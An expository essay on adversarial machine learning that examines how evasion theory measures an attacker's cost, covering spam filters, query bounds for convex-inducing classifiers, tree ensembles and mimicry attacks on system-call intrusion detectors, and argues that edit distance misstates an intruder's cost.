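# When edit distance does not measure an attacker's cost: intrusion detection and other settings without a natural metric

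## What is an attacker's cost measure, and why does evasion analysis need one?

Many security tools catch spam, network intrusions, fraud or malware with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into malicious and normal. Evasion means changing an attack so that a fixed detector labels it normal. Researchers who study how hard a detector is to evade need a cost measure, a number for how much each change costs the attacker. They usually use a mathematical distance and assume that the cost rises as the altered input gets further from the original attack. This assumption is reasonable for email spam, around which the theory developed. It is much harder to defend for intrusion detection and some other settings, where a change that covers a large distance may cost the attacker almost nothing and a tiny one may ruin the attack.

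The parts are easiest to see in spam filtering. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) uses the spam filter SpamBayes as a case study. SpamBayes gives every token (roughly, every word) a score based on how often it occurred in spam and in legitimate mail. It combines the scores of a message's tokens and compares the result with two thresholds, which divide mail into spam, "unsure" and legitimate. Because the filter works on token counts, anything the counts leave out, such as word order, cannot affect the verdict. The feature map is the procedure that turns a real object into the numbers a detector works on. For email, it can produce a very long list. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, extracted almost 290,000 yes-or-no features from 500,000 Hotmail messages.

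A spammer starts from the message he would send if there were no filter. Lowd and Meek describe this base attack, written x^A, as the email that makes the best sales pitch for the product. If the filter blocks it, he has to change it. According to Huang and colleagues, spammers tend either to disguise the words that look most like spam or to add words that don't. Both tactics let him keep most of the pitch.

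Evasion would be trivial if the attacker did not care which message got through, since a birthday greeting also passes the filter. Lowd and Meek illustrate this with a cost that is the same for every message. Their attacker starts with one message that passes, so under a constant cost that message is already optimal and he need not test the filter at all. A theory of evasion therefore needs a cost function A(x), which gives the cost to the attacker of sending x instead of x^A, the message he would most like to send.

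### Edit distance and ℓp distance

Edit distance is the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. If the units are words, the distance between "buy cheap pills now" and "buy pills right now" is 2. Deleting "cheap" and inserting "right" is enough, and a single edit is not, because the messages have equal length and differ in two positions. The distance also depends on the unit. Inserting a full stop into "cheap" is one edit in either words or characters, but deleting the word is one edit in words and five in characters, or six with its space.

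An ℓp distance works on feature vectors, and so comes after the feature map. In the weighted form that Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, use, the cost is

A(x) = ( Σ c_d · |x_d − x^A_d|^p )^(1/p)

where x_d is the value of feature d and c_d is the price the attacker puts on changing it. With p = 1 the formula just adds up the priced changes. Larger values of p give more say to the biggest single change: with all weights at 1, five changes of one unit in five different features cost 5 under ℓ1 and about 2.24 under ℓ2, while a change of five units in one feature costs 5 under both.

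To see what the weights do, suppose a toy filter adds 2 points for each "cheap" and 3 for each link to the shop, subtracts 1 for each "meeting", and blocks any message that scores above 4. The base attack contains three instances of "cheap" and one link. The table gives ℓ1 costs, first with every weight at 1, then with weights of 1 for "cheap", 0.25 for "meeting" and 50 for the link.

| Message | Score | Verdict | Cost, equal weights | Cost, unequal weights |
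|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base attack | 9 | spam | 0 | 0 |
| One "cheap" and the link removed | 4 | normal | 2 | 51 |
| "Meeting" added five times | 4 | normal | 5 | 1.25 |
| Birthday greeting with none of the three | 0 | normal | 4 | 53 |

The minimal adversarial cost, or MAC, is the lowest cost of any input that the detector labels normal. Here it is 2 with equal weights and 1.25 with the others. (Nelson and colleagues define it as an infimum, or greatest lower bound, because with continuous features, passing inputs may get ever closer to the filter's boundary without any one having the lowest cost.) A high MAC is supposed to mean that a detector is hard to evade, but with equal weights the message that attains it is an advertisement with no link to the shop, and the birthday greeting counts as a smaller change than five harmless extra words. Both columns use the same filter and the same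 spammer's message, so the difference in MAC comes only from the cost function.

In mathematics, a metric is a distance that meets three conditions. It is zero only between identical inputs, it is the same from x to y as from y to x, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance from x to z is never greater than the total distance through y. Edit distance is a metric, and so is a weighted ℓp distance if p is at least 1 and every weight is positive and finite. The triangle inequality can fail when p is less than 1. For example, with p = 1/2 and every weight equal to 1, changing two features by one unit each is a distance of 4 if they change together but a total of 2 if they change one at a time.

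These conditions guarantee little. A function that gives 0 for two identical inputs and 1 for any two different inputs satisfies them all, but it brings back the problem of the birthday greeting, since every change to the base attack costs the same. The distance between two messages can also differ from the distance between their vectors. Reordering the words of a message gives a positive edit distance, but a filter that only counts words receives the same vector, so the ℓp distance is zero.

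### Where the prices came from

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer who both know the costs. Changing feature i costs the spammer W_i, the total cost is the sum over the features changed, and getting a spam message through earns him a fixed gain. He looks for the lowest-cost altered message that the filter accepts, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage, and uses it only if it costs less than the gain. Otherwise he leaves the message unchanged.

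They required the cost to be only a "semi-metric", which drops the symmetry of a full metric. That seems right for an attacker who only ever moves away from his base attack. They kept the triangle inequality because someone who wants to change a feature from one value to another can always pass through a third. In the defence, a filter that expects disguises must identify which original messages the spammer would have turned into the one it received, and the inequality lets it narrow the candidates by testing single changes.

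Their experiments measured the spammer's cost in three ways. In the first scenario, he could only add words, at one unit each. In the second, added words cost 0.1 units per character. In the third, he could replace words with synonyms, at one unit per replacement. Getting a message past the filter gained him 20 units, enough to cover about twenty words or two hundred characters. The test mail came from a linguistics list and included 481 spam messages. With the lowest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the spammer changed them. It missed all 481 when he added words at a cost per word, 477 when the cost was per character, and 408 when he substituted synonyms. A filter that anticipated the spammer's best response missed 93, 94 and 164 in the same three scenarios.

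The filter that achieved this impressive recovery was given the spammer's exact costs. Dalvi and colleagues concede that this is unlikely in practice, think that each side could roughly guess the other's parameters, and leave imprecisely known costs to future work. The experiment therefore measures how much a defender gains from a correct cost function, but provides little evidence about what happens with a wrong one.

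The synonym scenario also shows that a sensible cost rule can easily fail to be a metric, although Dalvi and colleagues call the costs in all three scenarios metrics. Suppose "complimentary" may become "free", and "free" may become "loose" (as in a free translation), but "complimentary" may not become "loose" directly. The two permitted steps cost 2 in total and the direct change has infinite cost, so the triangle inequality fails. Letting the spammer chain replacements would fix this, but it would also let him change "complimentary gift" to "loose gift", which doesn't keep the meaning.

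Lowd and Meek instead studied an attacker who does not know the filter and has to learn about it by sending test messages. They also simplified the cost function. Their linear cost is the weighted ℓ1 distance from the base attack, which is the sum of the size of each feature's change times that feature's weight. Removing the product's name should hurt the pitch more than removing most other words, so its weight should be larger. They also studied a uniform version in which every weight is 1, and used it in their spam experiments. This version could describe a spammer who wants to add or obfuscate as few words as possible.

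Using a list of 23,000 English words, the simulated attacker got past a naive Bayes filter with a median of 23 word changes and a maximum entropy filter with a median of 10. The worst case for naive Bayes took 723 changes. The spammer modelled by Dalvi and colleagues would have given up long before that, because his gain was 20. A linear cost has no such ceiling, so a message with 723 changes still counts as a successful evasion, though at a high cost.

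### Why edit distance is defensible for spam

The argument for edit distance in this setting rests on the fact that a person has to read the message and be persuaded. Lowd and Meek reason that if x^A is the best pitch available, each change makes it less effective. More altered words then mean, roughly, fewer sales. Nelson and colleagues call the ℓ1 norm "a natural measure of edit distance for email spam", which is fair so long as the features are word counts and order hardly matters. (A substitution is one edit and changes two counts, so the two numbers need not agree exactly.)

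This argument uses two ideas of cost. In *Query Strategies*, Nelson and colleagues say the spammer's cost measures how much he must modify the message. In *Classifier Evasion*, a position paper by largely the same group, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues describe it as the change in the message's value after modification. The spammer cares about lost value, but a researcher can compute the amount of modification. Edit distance is a good cost for spam to the extent that it tracks lost value, an empirical claim that these papers assume. Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek chose their costs by hand, and neither experiment compares them with sales or replies.

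It is easy to find changes for which edit distance tracks the attacker's cost poorly. A spammer who pastes irrelevant text far below his pitch adds many words but may lose few readers. Dalvi and colleagues describe the added words in their first scenario as unnecessary and say they leave the original content intact, but still assign each one a full unit of cost.

Weighting the features solves part of this problem. The standard example is the payload link, the address the spammer wants the reader to visit. Nelson and colleagues suggest larger weights for tokens like this, which are more costly to remove, and they allow two extreme values. An infinite weight means that the feature must keep its value from the base attack. A weight of zero means that the attacker does not care about the feature, in which case two different inputs can be at distance zero and the cost is no longer a metric. Either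 setting can describe an attacker accurately, but someone has to know which features need it. Each weight also applies to only one feature. Adding text below the pitch may change the same word counts by the same amounts as adding text in the middle of it, and then no choice of weights can give the two edits different costs.

### One number, three jobs

So far, the distance has mainly measured the attacker's cost. Evasion analysis also uses it to define which changes are possible and to justify assuming that the altered input is still the same attack.

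A cost measure can rule out a change by giving it infinite cost. Dalvi and colleagues prove that their game always has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone, when each change either costs one unit or is impossible. Such a cost function is almost entirely a list of permitted changes. An ℓp distance with finite weights instead gives every vector a finite cost, including vectors that no email can produce. If a filter has one feature for the word "cheap" and another for the phrase "cheap pills", a vector with the phrase but not the word is one unit from a vector with both, even though no message can contain the phrase without the word.

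*Classifier Evasion* points out that several emails may share a feature vector, and that some vectors may correspond to no real object. An attacker who has found a promising vector must therefore work backwards to something he can send. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) describe this step as generally difficult. Lowd and Meek had already warned that in some domains the mapping between objects and vectors may be so hard to determine that the attacker cannot define a cost over the feature space.

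Of the three jobs, sameness is the least explicit. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will stop altering an email before it becomes useless as an advertisement, and their experiments approximate that limit with a budget of about twenty words. Deleting the link stays within the budget but leaves nothing to click on, while pasting a page of news under the pitch exceeds the budget but leaves the advertisement intact. Synonym substitutions can also change the meaning at low cost. Changing "complimentary" to "free" and then to "loose" has a cost of 2, and each step is a legitimate synonym, but "loose" no longer means "complimentary".

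For spam, one number can serve all three purposes passably, because nearly any edit to the text is possible, most edits to the pitch cost the spammer something, and a handful of them usually leave it recognisable. These facts about advertisements and their readers don't follow from the definition of a metric. *Classifier Evasion* applies the same framework to an intruder who has a preferred sequence of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and wants a near-optimal sequence that the detector accepts. It offers edit distance as a possible cost for the spammer, but names no distance for the intruder and says only that practical use "requires careful selection of costs".

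## What do the evasion theorems prove once a distance is given?

Once someone has chosen a cost function, we can ask how hard a detector is to evade. Near-optimal evasion is the problem of finding, with few queries, an input that the detector labels normal and whose cost is at most 1+ε times the MAC. A query is a test input whose label the attacker sees, such as a message sent to his own account on a public webmail system. With ε = 0.1, the input's cost can be at most 10% above the lowest cost of any evading input.

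Lowd and Meek posed this problem and solved it for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to detectors with a convex attack region (the inputs labelled "attack") or a convex normal region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions of a linear classifier are convex because a flat boundary separates them. If an anomaly detector draws a sphere around typical traffic and treats everything outside as an attack, only its normal region is convex.

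The assumptions in this theory favor the attacker. He knows the features and the family the detector belongs to, though not the detector itself. He has his base attack and one input that passes, he can query any point in feature space, and the detector never changes or gives random answers. Nelson and colleagues call a search efficient if the number of queries grows at most polynomially in D, the number of features, and L, the number of steps a binary search needs to find the MAC to the required accuracy. Growth like D² or D⁵ qualifies, but growth like 2^D does not.

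To compute L, start with an upper bound on the MAC, which can be the cost of the input that passes, and a lower bound, a cost below which every input is an attack. If R is the ratio of the upper bound to the lower,

L = ⌈ log₂( log₂ R / log₂(1+ε) ) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Each step tests the geometric mean of the two bounds, which replaces the ratio with its square root. If the bounds start a factor of 1,000 apart, the ratio falls to 31.6, 5.6, 2.4, 1.54, 1.24, 1.11 and then 1.06. For ε = 0.1 it has to be 1.1 or less, so L = 7. Starting a factor of a million apart would add only one step.

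### Searching along the axes

For a convex attack region and an ℓ1 cost, Nelson and colleagues use a method they call multi-line search. The attacker picks a trial cost C between his two bounds. He then queries the 2D inputs that raise or lower a single feature by C/c_d, where c_d is the feature's weight. These inputs are the corners of the ℓ1 ball of size C, the set of all inputs that cost at most C.

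If the detector labels any corner normal, the attacker has an evading input of cost C, and C becomes the new upper bound. If it labels every corner an attack, every input in the ball is an attack, and C becomes the new lower bound.

If the attack region is convex, 2D queries can settle the matter for infinitely many inputs. Suppose all weights are 1 and some input raises one feature by 3 and another by 2, at a cost of 5. This input lies three fifths of the way along the straight line from the corner that raises only the second feature by 5 to the corner that raises only the first by 5. If both corners are in the convex attack region, then the input between them is too. The same argument works for any number of changed features. As a result, when the search finds a cheaper evading input than the one the attacker started with, that input always differs from the base attack in exactly one feature.

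With D = 20 there are 40 corners, so seven steps take at most 280 queries. The attacker can often use fewer, because he stops a round at the first "normal" label and drops every direction that the detector labelled an attack at that cost. For a linear detector, only one direction per feature can matter, so the maximum falls to 140.

Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version, which takes about √L steps along one direction before checking the others and needs on the order of L + √L·D queries. In the example with ε = 0.1, the refinement doesn't help, because the explicit bound in their proof is 287 queries, compared with 280 without it. If the attacker wants more accuracy, with ε = 0.05, L rises to 8 and the refinement lowers the guarantee from 320 queries to 288. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least D or L queries, whichever is greater, to guarantee success, so the worst-case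 requirement for ε = 0.1 is between 20 and 280.

The attacker can do all of this without reconstructing the detector. Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries, but he only needs to learn the part near the undetected instance closest to his original attack.

### When the normal region is the convex one

The corner test fails if the normal region is convex and the attack region is not. All 2D corners of an ℓ1 ball can then be attacks even though the middle of one face touches the normal region, so checking the corners no longer proves that the whole ball lies in the attack region.

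For this case Nelson and colleagues borrow a randomised method from Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala. For each trial cost, the attacker checks whether the cost ball and the normal region overlap. Starting from the input that passes, he takes a random walk through the normal region, using queries to stay inside it, and collects a sample of points. If one of them costs no more than the trial cost, the two overlap and he can stop. Otherwise he averages half of the sample to estimate the region's centre, cuts the region there with a plane, and keeps the side that contains the cost ball. With high probability each cut removes at least a third of the volume. After enough cuts without success, he can conclude that the ball and the normal region very probably do not overlap.

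The method makes on the order of D cuts, where D is the number of features, with D sample points per cut and D³ steps of the walk per point. That gives D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features, D⁵ is 3.2 million, and the real number also depends on constants that this notation leaves out. "Efficient" here describes how the number of queries grows with D, so the search could easily be impractical for someone who has to send every query as a message.

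Unlike the corner test, this method works for every ℓp cost with p ≥ 1. The attacker needs only a convex cost and a formula for choosing which side of each cut to keep.

### The same detector under another norm

For detectors with a convex attack region, changing the norm can make an easy search practically impossible. Nelson and colleagues prove that with an ℓ2 cost, any algorithm needs at least

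( (1+ε)² / ((1+ε)² − 1) )^((D−2)/2)

queries in the worst case. With D = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 1.21/0.21 to the power 9, or about 7 million. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, derives a tighter formula, which raises the figure to about 170 million. The ℓ1 search needed at most 280 for the same number of features, the same accuracy and the same ratio between the starting bounds.

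If a detector's attack region is a sphere centred on the base attack, every query inside the sphere gets the label "attack". But the attacker would have seen the same labels if the attack region were only the smallest convex region containing those queries. If he has left a wide gap between the directions he tried, this smaller region has a flat side across the gap, and there the normal region comes much closer to the base attack. He then can't tell which of the two detectors he is facing, and no input is near-optimal for both.

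To rule this out with ε = 0.1, he has to query enough directions that every other direction is within about 25 degrees of one of them. In two dimensions, eight directions are enough, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is where the 7 million comes from. An ℓ1 ball in D dimensions avoids the problem because it has only 2D corners and the whole ball lies within the region they span.

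For other values of p above 1, the exponential bound holds when ε is below 2^((p−1)/p) − 1, which is 0.065 for p = 1.1. For ℓ∞, where the cost is the size of the largest single change, the bound holds for any ε below 1. The formula for ℓ∞ gives about 2,400 queries with 20 features and ε = 0.1. The table shows the results for both kinds of region.

| Cost | Queries, convex attack region | Queries, convex normal region |
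|---|---|---|
| ℓp with p below 1 | polynomial, along the same 2D directions | generally a hard problem, since the cost is not convex |
| ℓ1 | order L + √L·D | order D⁵ |
| ℓ2 | exponential in D for every fixed ε | order D⁵ |
| other ℓp with p above 1 | exponential in D for small ε | order D⁵ |

At 20 features, the polynomial D⁵ (3.2 million) and the exponential ℓ2 bound (7 million) are similar in size. At 40 features, D⁵ is about 100 million and the ℓ2 bound is about 280 trillion.

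Nelson and colleagues argue in *Classifier Evasion* that lower bounds on the number of probes "provide significant evidence of effective security", but that evidence depends on using the right norm. For the same family of detectors, finding a near-optimal attack may take 7 million queries if the attacker's cost is measured with ℓ2, but at most 280 if it is measured with ℓ1. If each change really adds separately to the attacker's cost, the defender cannot rely on the ℓ2 figure for protection.

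Even for an attacker whose cost is ℓ2, the bound covers only the worst case over all detectors with a convex attack region, and particular detectors may be much easier to evade. (A linear detector also has a convex normal region, so the D⁵ method works against it.) The bound also applies only to attackers who want a cost within 10% of the minimum. The simple search along the axes still works for ℓ2 if the attacker accepts a cost more than √D times the MAC, which is about 4.5 times when D is 20. An attacker who accepts five times the minimum needs at most six steps of 40 queries, or 240 in total.

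### What the proofs take from the cost

All of these search methods need an explicit formula for the cost. Multi-line search uses each weight c_d to place its queries, and the randomised method uses the slope of the cost to determine where to cut. An attacker may know his own weights, but a researcher analysing the detector has to guess them. Nelson warns in his thesis that a defence in the style of Dalvi and colleagues may have new blind spots if its cost function is inaccurate. If the weights are wrong, multi-line search still returns an input that passes the detector, but that input's cost is near-minimal only under the assumed weights.

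Every search method requires one of the detector's two regions to be convex, and the method for convex normal regions also requires a convex cost. Both conditions make sense only in a space where every point on a straight line between two inputs is also a possible input. Strings of words or system calls don't form such a space. The theorems cover ℓp distances between vectors of real numbers, so they apply to edit distance only if a feature map produces vectors whose ℓp distances match the edit distances, as word counts roughly do for email.

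The theorems do not cover yes-or-no features, such as those in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, because these features have no intermediate values. Lowd and Meek had proved a weaker guarantee for linear classifiers with such features and equal weights. In 2010, Nelson and colleagues knew of no other positive result beyond detectors with a convex region.

Finally, the attacker has to be able to probe the cost balls with queries. For multi-line search, the cost must be zero at the base attack and grow in proportion to distance along any ray from it, so that binary search works. A small number of queries must also be able to enclose the ball. The attacker can leave a feature with infinite weight out of the search, but a feature with zero weight invalidates the guarantee. Because he can change it without limit at no cost, even the ball of cost zero is unbounded, and an evading input might lie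 arbitrarily far out in it. If changing zero-weight features is enough to evade the detector, the MAC is zero, and so is 1.1 times the MAC, so only a zero-cost evasion counts as near-optimal.

Nelson and colleagues suggest giving each free feature a small weight, running the search, and repeating with ever smaller weights. This may well find a free evasion if there is one, but they don't prove that it will. The theory is therefore weakest for attackers who can change, at no cost, much of what the detector measures.

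### Tree ensembles and costs that split by feature

Many practical detectors, such as tree ensembles, have regions that aren't convex. Each tree in an ensemble sends an input down a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature is below 0.5, and assigns it the number at the end of the path. The ensemble adds these numbers, and the sign of the total decides the label.

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) studies how an attacker who has the complete model, and so needs no queries, can evade such a detector by finding the input nearest to the original that gets a different label. The paper first shows that finding any input with a positive total, even ignoring distance, is NP-complete, so no efficient method can solve every case unless many famously hard problems can also be solved efficiently.

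Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a tree ensemble. The task in the puzzle is to satisfy every clause at once, where a clause is a statement such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For a puzzle with 13 clauses, they build 13 trees. Each tree contributes 1 if its clause is true and −13 if it is false. Even one false clause makes the total negative, so an input with a positive total solves the puzzle. The difficulty of finding such an input has nothing to do with the attacker's cost, since it arises before anyone has chosen a distance. The hardness in the ℓ2 bound of Nelson and colleagues does come from the distance.

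Such a worst case is weak evidence about the trees people train in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues express the search for the nearest evasion as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, and report acceptable running times on common models. The program has variables for the outcome of each test and for the end point reached in each tree, and constraints that keep them consistent.

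The program computes the attacker's cost from the trees' thresholds, which divide each feature's range into intervals. All values within an interval lead to the same results in every tree, so moving a feature into a given interval has a fixed minimum cost, and the program can add up these costs. This works for ℓ0 (the number of features changed), ℓ1 and ℓ2, while ℓ∞ needs one extra variable. Features can also have different weights, as in a spammer's cost.

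In handwritten digit recognition, boosted trees and random forests were consistently easier to evade than logistic regression, a neural network and several other models. The solver finds the exact minimum distance, so these results depend on the distances used rather than on the skill of the attack. The digit experiment has no real attacker who must spend money or effort to change a pixel.

The authors say they treat the cost as "decomposable over the feature dimensions", meaning that it splits into a separate cost for each feature. An attacker's real costs often don't split this way. A spammer who deletes a sentence lowers a dozen word counts with one edit, and a sum over features counts that edit a dozen times. Kantchelian and colleagues also note that if every feature is yes-or-no, the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest evasion is always 1. This is again a constant cost, under which a birthday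 greeting is as good for a spammer as a sales pitch. They work directly with feature vectors and don't model how features are extracted from real objects, although they suggest that extra constraints in the program could model part of this.

### Inputs that exist and costs that are good enough

Nelson's thesis has a section on how real-world evasion differs from his theorems. One difference is that evasion can be harder than the theory suggests, because a real attacker can query only with real objects, and some feature vectors correspond to no real object. For example, no email contains a word 1.7 times, and if a detector uses both a number and its square as features, no input has the values 1 and 7.

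The toy spam filter from the previous section shows how this can distort the MAC. With equal weights, the lowest-cost real message that got past the filter had a cost of 2. Multi-line search would find a lower cost by changing only the link count, which has the largest effect on the score. It would reduce the count from 1 to about −0.67, at a cost of about 1.67. This vector passes the filter, but no message can have a negative number of links.

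The other difference makes evasion easier. Most attackers don't need a near-optimal input, only one that passes and whose cost is within their limit. Nelson calls near-optimality a surrogate for this goal and describes an alternative cost that treats all inputs below some limit as equally good. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' paper, who earns 20 units for each message that gets through, has no reason to keep searching once he has found a disguise that costs 3, even if another would cost 2. Under an ℓ2 cost, settling for such an input can reduce the number of queries from millions to a few hundred.

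The methods in the theorems can require too many queries to be practical. Each step of the simple search would take up to 580,000 queries against a detector with almost 290,000 features, the number Lowd and Meek extracted from the Hotmail messages. Nelson thinks that a real attacker facing so many features may need to succeed with fewer queries than there are features, but his lower bound shows that no method can guarantee a near-optimal attack with so few queries when the attack region is convex. The queries are also conspicuous because multi-line search places them all around the base attack. A defender who notices them can easily work out what the attacker is trying to send, and might reply with false labels.

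He therefore suggests asking instead how far a given number of queries can reduce the cost, on average or in the worst case. That would be closer to the choice a real attacker faces, but the answer would still be in units of A(x).

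## Why does edit distance give the wrong cost for attacks on system-call detectors?

A host-based intrusion detector looks for attacks in the activity of a single computer. Many such detectors record the system calls a program makes, such as requests to open a file or start another program, and compare their order with the order in normal runs. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues name no distance for measuring the intruder's cost, and Huang and colleagues don't add one when they repeat the example a year later. Edit distance looks like an obvious choice because these detectors work on sequences.

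*Classifier Evasion* lists three ways an intruder can disguise an attack. He can insert no-ops (calls that have no effect), replace calls with synonymous ones, or choose a different exploit (a method of taking advantage of a flaw in a program). Edit distance can give a badly wrong cost for all three.

A sliding-window detector, for example, trains by storing every stretch of k consecutive calls that occurs in normal runs. With k = 3, it stores AAB, ABA and BAA from the normal sequence A A B A A. To check a new sequence, the detector moves a window of k calls along it, one call at a time. In the simplest version, it raises an alarm if any window holds a stretch it hasn't stored. An attack at least k calls long therefore gets through exactly when its shortest stretch that never occurs in normal runs is longer than k.

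### A hundred edits that cost almost nothing

Suppose a program mostly makes three calls, A, B and C. A has no effect on the attack. B prepares the damage and C does it, but only if B came first. The program also uses B and C in normal runs, with harmless arguments (details passed with a call, such as a file name), and each B and C there has at least 200 A's on either side. The detector records only call names. The base attack is B followed immediately by C, inside a long sequence of A's.

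The detector's window is 101 calls long. No window from a normal run contains both B and C, so the detector flags the base attack. If the intruder puts 100 A's between B and C, no window contains both, and the detector labels the sequence normal. With 99 A's, one window would still contain both.

The table compares this change with some others. In the last row, a different exploit does the same damage with 30 other calls. The program also makes these calls in normal runs, in the same order and with long sequences of A's around them.

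| Change to the base attack | Verdict | Edit distance | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | attack | 0 | works if nobody stops it |
| 100 A's inserted between B and C | normal | 100 | works, slightly later |
| C deleted | normal | 1 | does no damage |
| B and C swapped | attack | 2 | does no damage |
| B and C replaced by the other exploit | normal | 30 | does the same damage |

Under edit distance, the MAC is 1. With ε = 0.1, only sequences one edit away from the base attack count as near-optimal, and every such sequence that passes the detector is missing either B or C. A search that met this standard would therefore give the intruder an attack that does nothing. The padded attack, which he would want to use, has a cost 100 times the MAC.

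Rescaling the distance can't fix this, because any function that increases with distance, such as the square root or logarithm, would still make deleting C look easier than inserting 100 A's.

The researcher might instead forbid changes that remove B or C. The MAC is then k − 1, because the intruder has to put at least that many calls between them. If the defender lengthens the window from 6 calls to 101, the intruder only has to make 95 more calls that do nothing, but the MAC rises from 5 to 100, as if the detector had become 20 times as hard to evade.

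A longer window may still help the defender, because the intruder has to find filler that looks normal over longer stretches. This is easy in the toy example, where A's are everywhere, but it could be impossible if the program never makes a long run of harmless calls. Either way, the difficulty is finding suitable filler, but edit distance increases with the filler's length.

Turning the sequences into feature vectors doesn't help either. Suppose each feature counts how often a particular stretch of six calls occurs. Inserting an A into the long run of A's adds one more stretch of six A's, so the ℓ1 distance is 1. Inserting an A between B and C removes five stretches and creates six new ones, so the ℓ1 distance is 11. Yet both insertions have an edit distance of 1 and take the intruder almost no effort.

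### Mimicry attacks in 2002

Two groups showed in 2002 that intruders could exploit this kind of weakness in existing detectors through mimicry attacks, so called because the altered exploit imitates normal behavior.

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion studied stide, a detector that examines call sequences through a window of fixed length. Huang and colleagues report that the three researchers modified exploits of passwd and traceroute, two standard Unix programs, to achieve the same ends with different call sequences. In the modified attacks, the shortest stretch that did not occur in normal runs was longer than stide's window, so stide could not distinguish the attacks from normal activity. The same is true of the padded attack in the toy example, whose shortest unseen stretch runs from B to C and is 102 calls long, one more than the window can hold.

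Wagner and Soto independently developed mimicry attacks against pH, another sequence-based detector. According to Huang and colleagues, Wagner and Soto used finite automata to build a framework for testing whether a detector is vulnerable to mimicry for a particular exploit. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it.

For the toy example, such a test could use two automata. One would accept every sequence in which B comes before C, whatever lies between them. The other would keep track of the last 100 calls and accept every sequence that the detector labels normal. A computer can then search the combined states of the two automata for a sequence that both accept. The intruder can evade the detector with this exploit if and only if a full search finds one. In this case, it would find a sequence with 100 A's between B and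 C. The test needs a definition of a working attack, but it doesn't need a cost.

Huang and colleagues say that work of this kind only implicitly assumes that an attacker prefers high-value attacks, while the cost-based theories state this assumption explicitly. The mimicry studies are good evidence that an intruder can change a sequence enough to pass a detector and still achieve his purpose, but they don't establish how much the rewriting costs him.

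The query bounds also don't apply to the attacks in these studies. Nelson and colleagues note in *Query Strategies* that both groups worked out their modifications by analysing the detectors offline rather than by sending queries. *Classifier Evasion* points out that an attacker who knows exactly which detector he faces can find a near-optimal input without any queries. A lower bound of 7 million queries therefore gives no protection against an intruder who can study a copy of the detector.

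### Which metric conditions fail

Edit distance satisfies every condition for a metric, but the intruder's real cost can violate all of them.

Synonymous calls break the rule that only identical inputs are at distance zero. If B′ does the same job as B, the intruder can replace B C with B′ C at no cost, even though the sequences differ. This is fairly harmless, since a researcher can group sequences with the same effect and measure the cost between groups.

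The opposite case, where two different attacks produce the same sequence of call names, is more awkward. If the intruder changes the argument of C to name a harmless file, the attack no longer does any damage. The detector still receives the same call names, so the edit distance is zero.

The factor 1+ε is also a poor standard when costs are close to zero. Suppose each inserted A costs 0.001 and the intruder can't remove B or C. If the MAC is then 0.1, or 100 inserted A's, an attack can have at most 110 to count as near-optimal with ε = 0.1. An attack with 150 inserted A's would cost 0.15 and fail the standard, although no intruder would care about the difference.

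In his thesis, Nelson also considers an additive standard, which lets the cost exceed the MAC by a fixed amount η. This can work even without a known positive lower bound on the MAC. With η = 1, the intruder could insert up to 1,100 A's, which seems much closer to his real attitude. But Nelson finds the standard awkward because it depends on the unit of cost. If the researcher expresses the same costs in thousandths, η = 1 allows only 101 A's.

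The cost of switching between exploits is not symmetric if one is public and the other depends on a flaw that only a few people know about. An intruder who has the secret exploit can easily switch to the public one, but switching the other way may require a lot of research. This asymmetry has little effect on the query theory, which only uses costs from one base attack, but it becomes important when the intruder could start from several attacks.

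*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes targeted attacks, which focus on one input, from indiscriminate attacks, which can use any of a wide class of inputs. One of its examples is a spammer who can send any of many variants of his message. An intruder with several exploits is in a similar position, so there may be no single x^A from which to measure his cost.

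A metric, as usually defined, also has to be finite. Deleting C is one edit, but if the intruder needs the damage that C does, no finite distance describes the change. He can't exclude C from his search, as he could a feature with infinite weight, because C has no fixed position in a sequence. It can come after any number of A's, and the 30 calls of the other exploit can replace it.

The triangle inequality can fail when a researcher rounds small costs down to zero. Suppose each inserted A costs 0.001, so that a million of them cost 1,000, perhaps because they delay the attack until somebody notices it. If the researcher treats a single insertion as free, a path of a million single insertions costs nothing, but inserting all million at once still costs 1,000.

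Barreno and colleagues assign a cost to each combination of an input, its true label and the detector's label, rather than using a distance. A negative cost is a benefit. An undetected break-in can therefore be worth the same to the intruder with or without padding, and the sequence without C can be worth nothing, which ranks the toy sequences correctly. The costs could also include the effort of finding or rewriting an exploit, but the definition gives no formula for calculating these numbers, so a researcher would have to justify a value for every sequence.

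### Can weighted edits repair the distance?

A natural reply is to use a weighted edit distance, which assigns a cost to each kind of edit, such as inserting an A, deleting a C or replacing B with B′, and takes the lowest total cost of any series of edits that turns one sequence into the other. In the toy example, inserting an A could have a cost of 0.001, deleting or replacing C could have infinite cost, and replacing B with B′ could have zero cost. The padded attack then has a cost of 0.1, and the sequence without C has infinite cost.

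Weighted edit distance solves much of the problem, and it may be enough for a study that only considers harmless padding and one known exploit. But it can give the wrong cost when the cost of an edit depends on where it occurs or what else the intruder changes.

Suppose an attack calls B and then C, and that calling C before B crashes the program. Adding a second C at the end gives B C C, which still works. Adding it at the beginning gives C B C, which crashes the program before the attack has done anything. Both changes insert one C, so any fixed cost for inserting C must be wrong for at least one of them.

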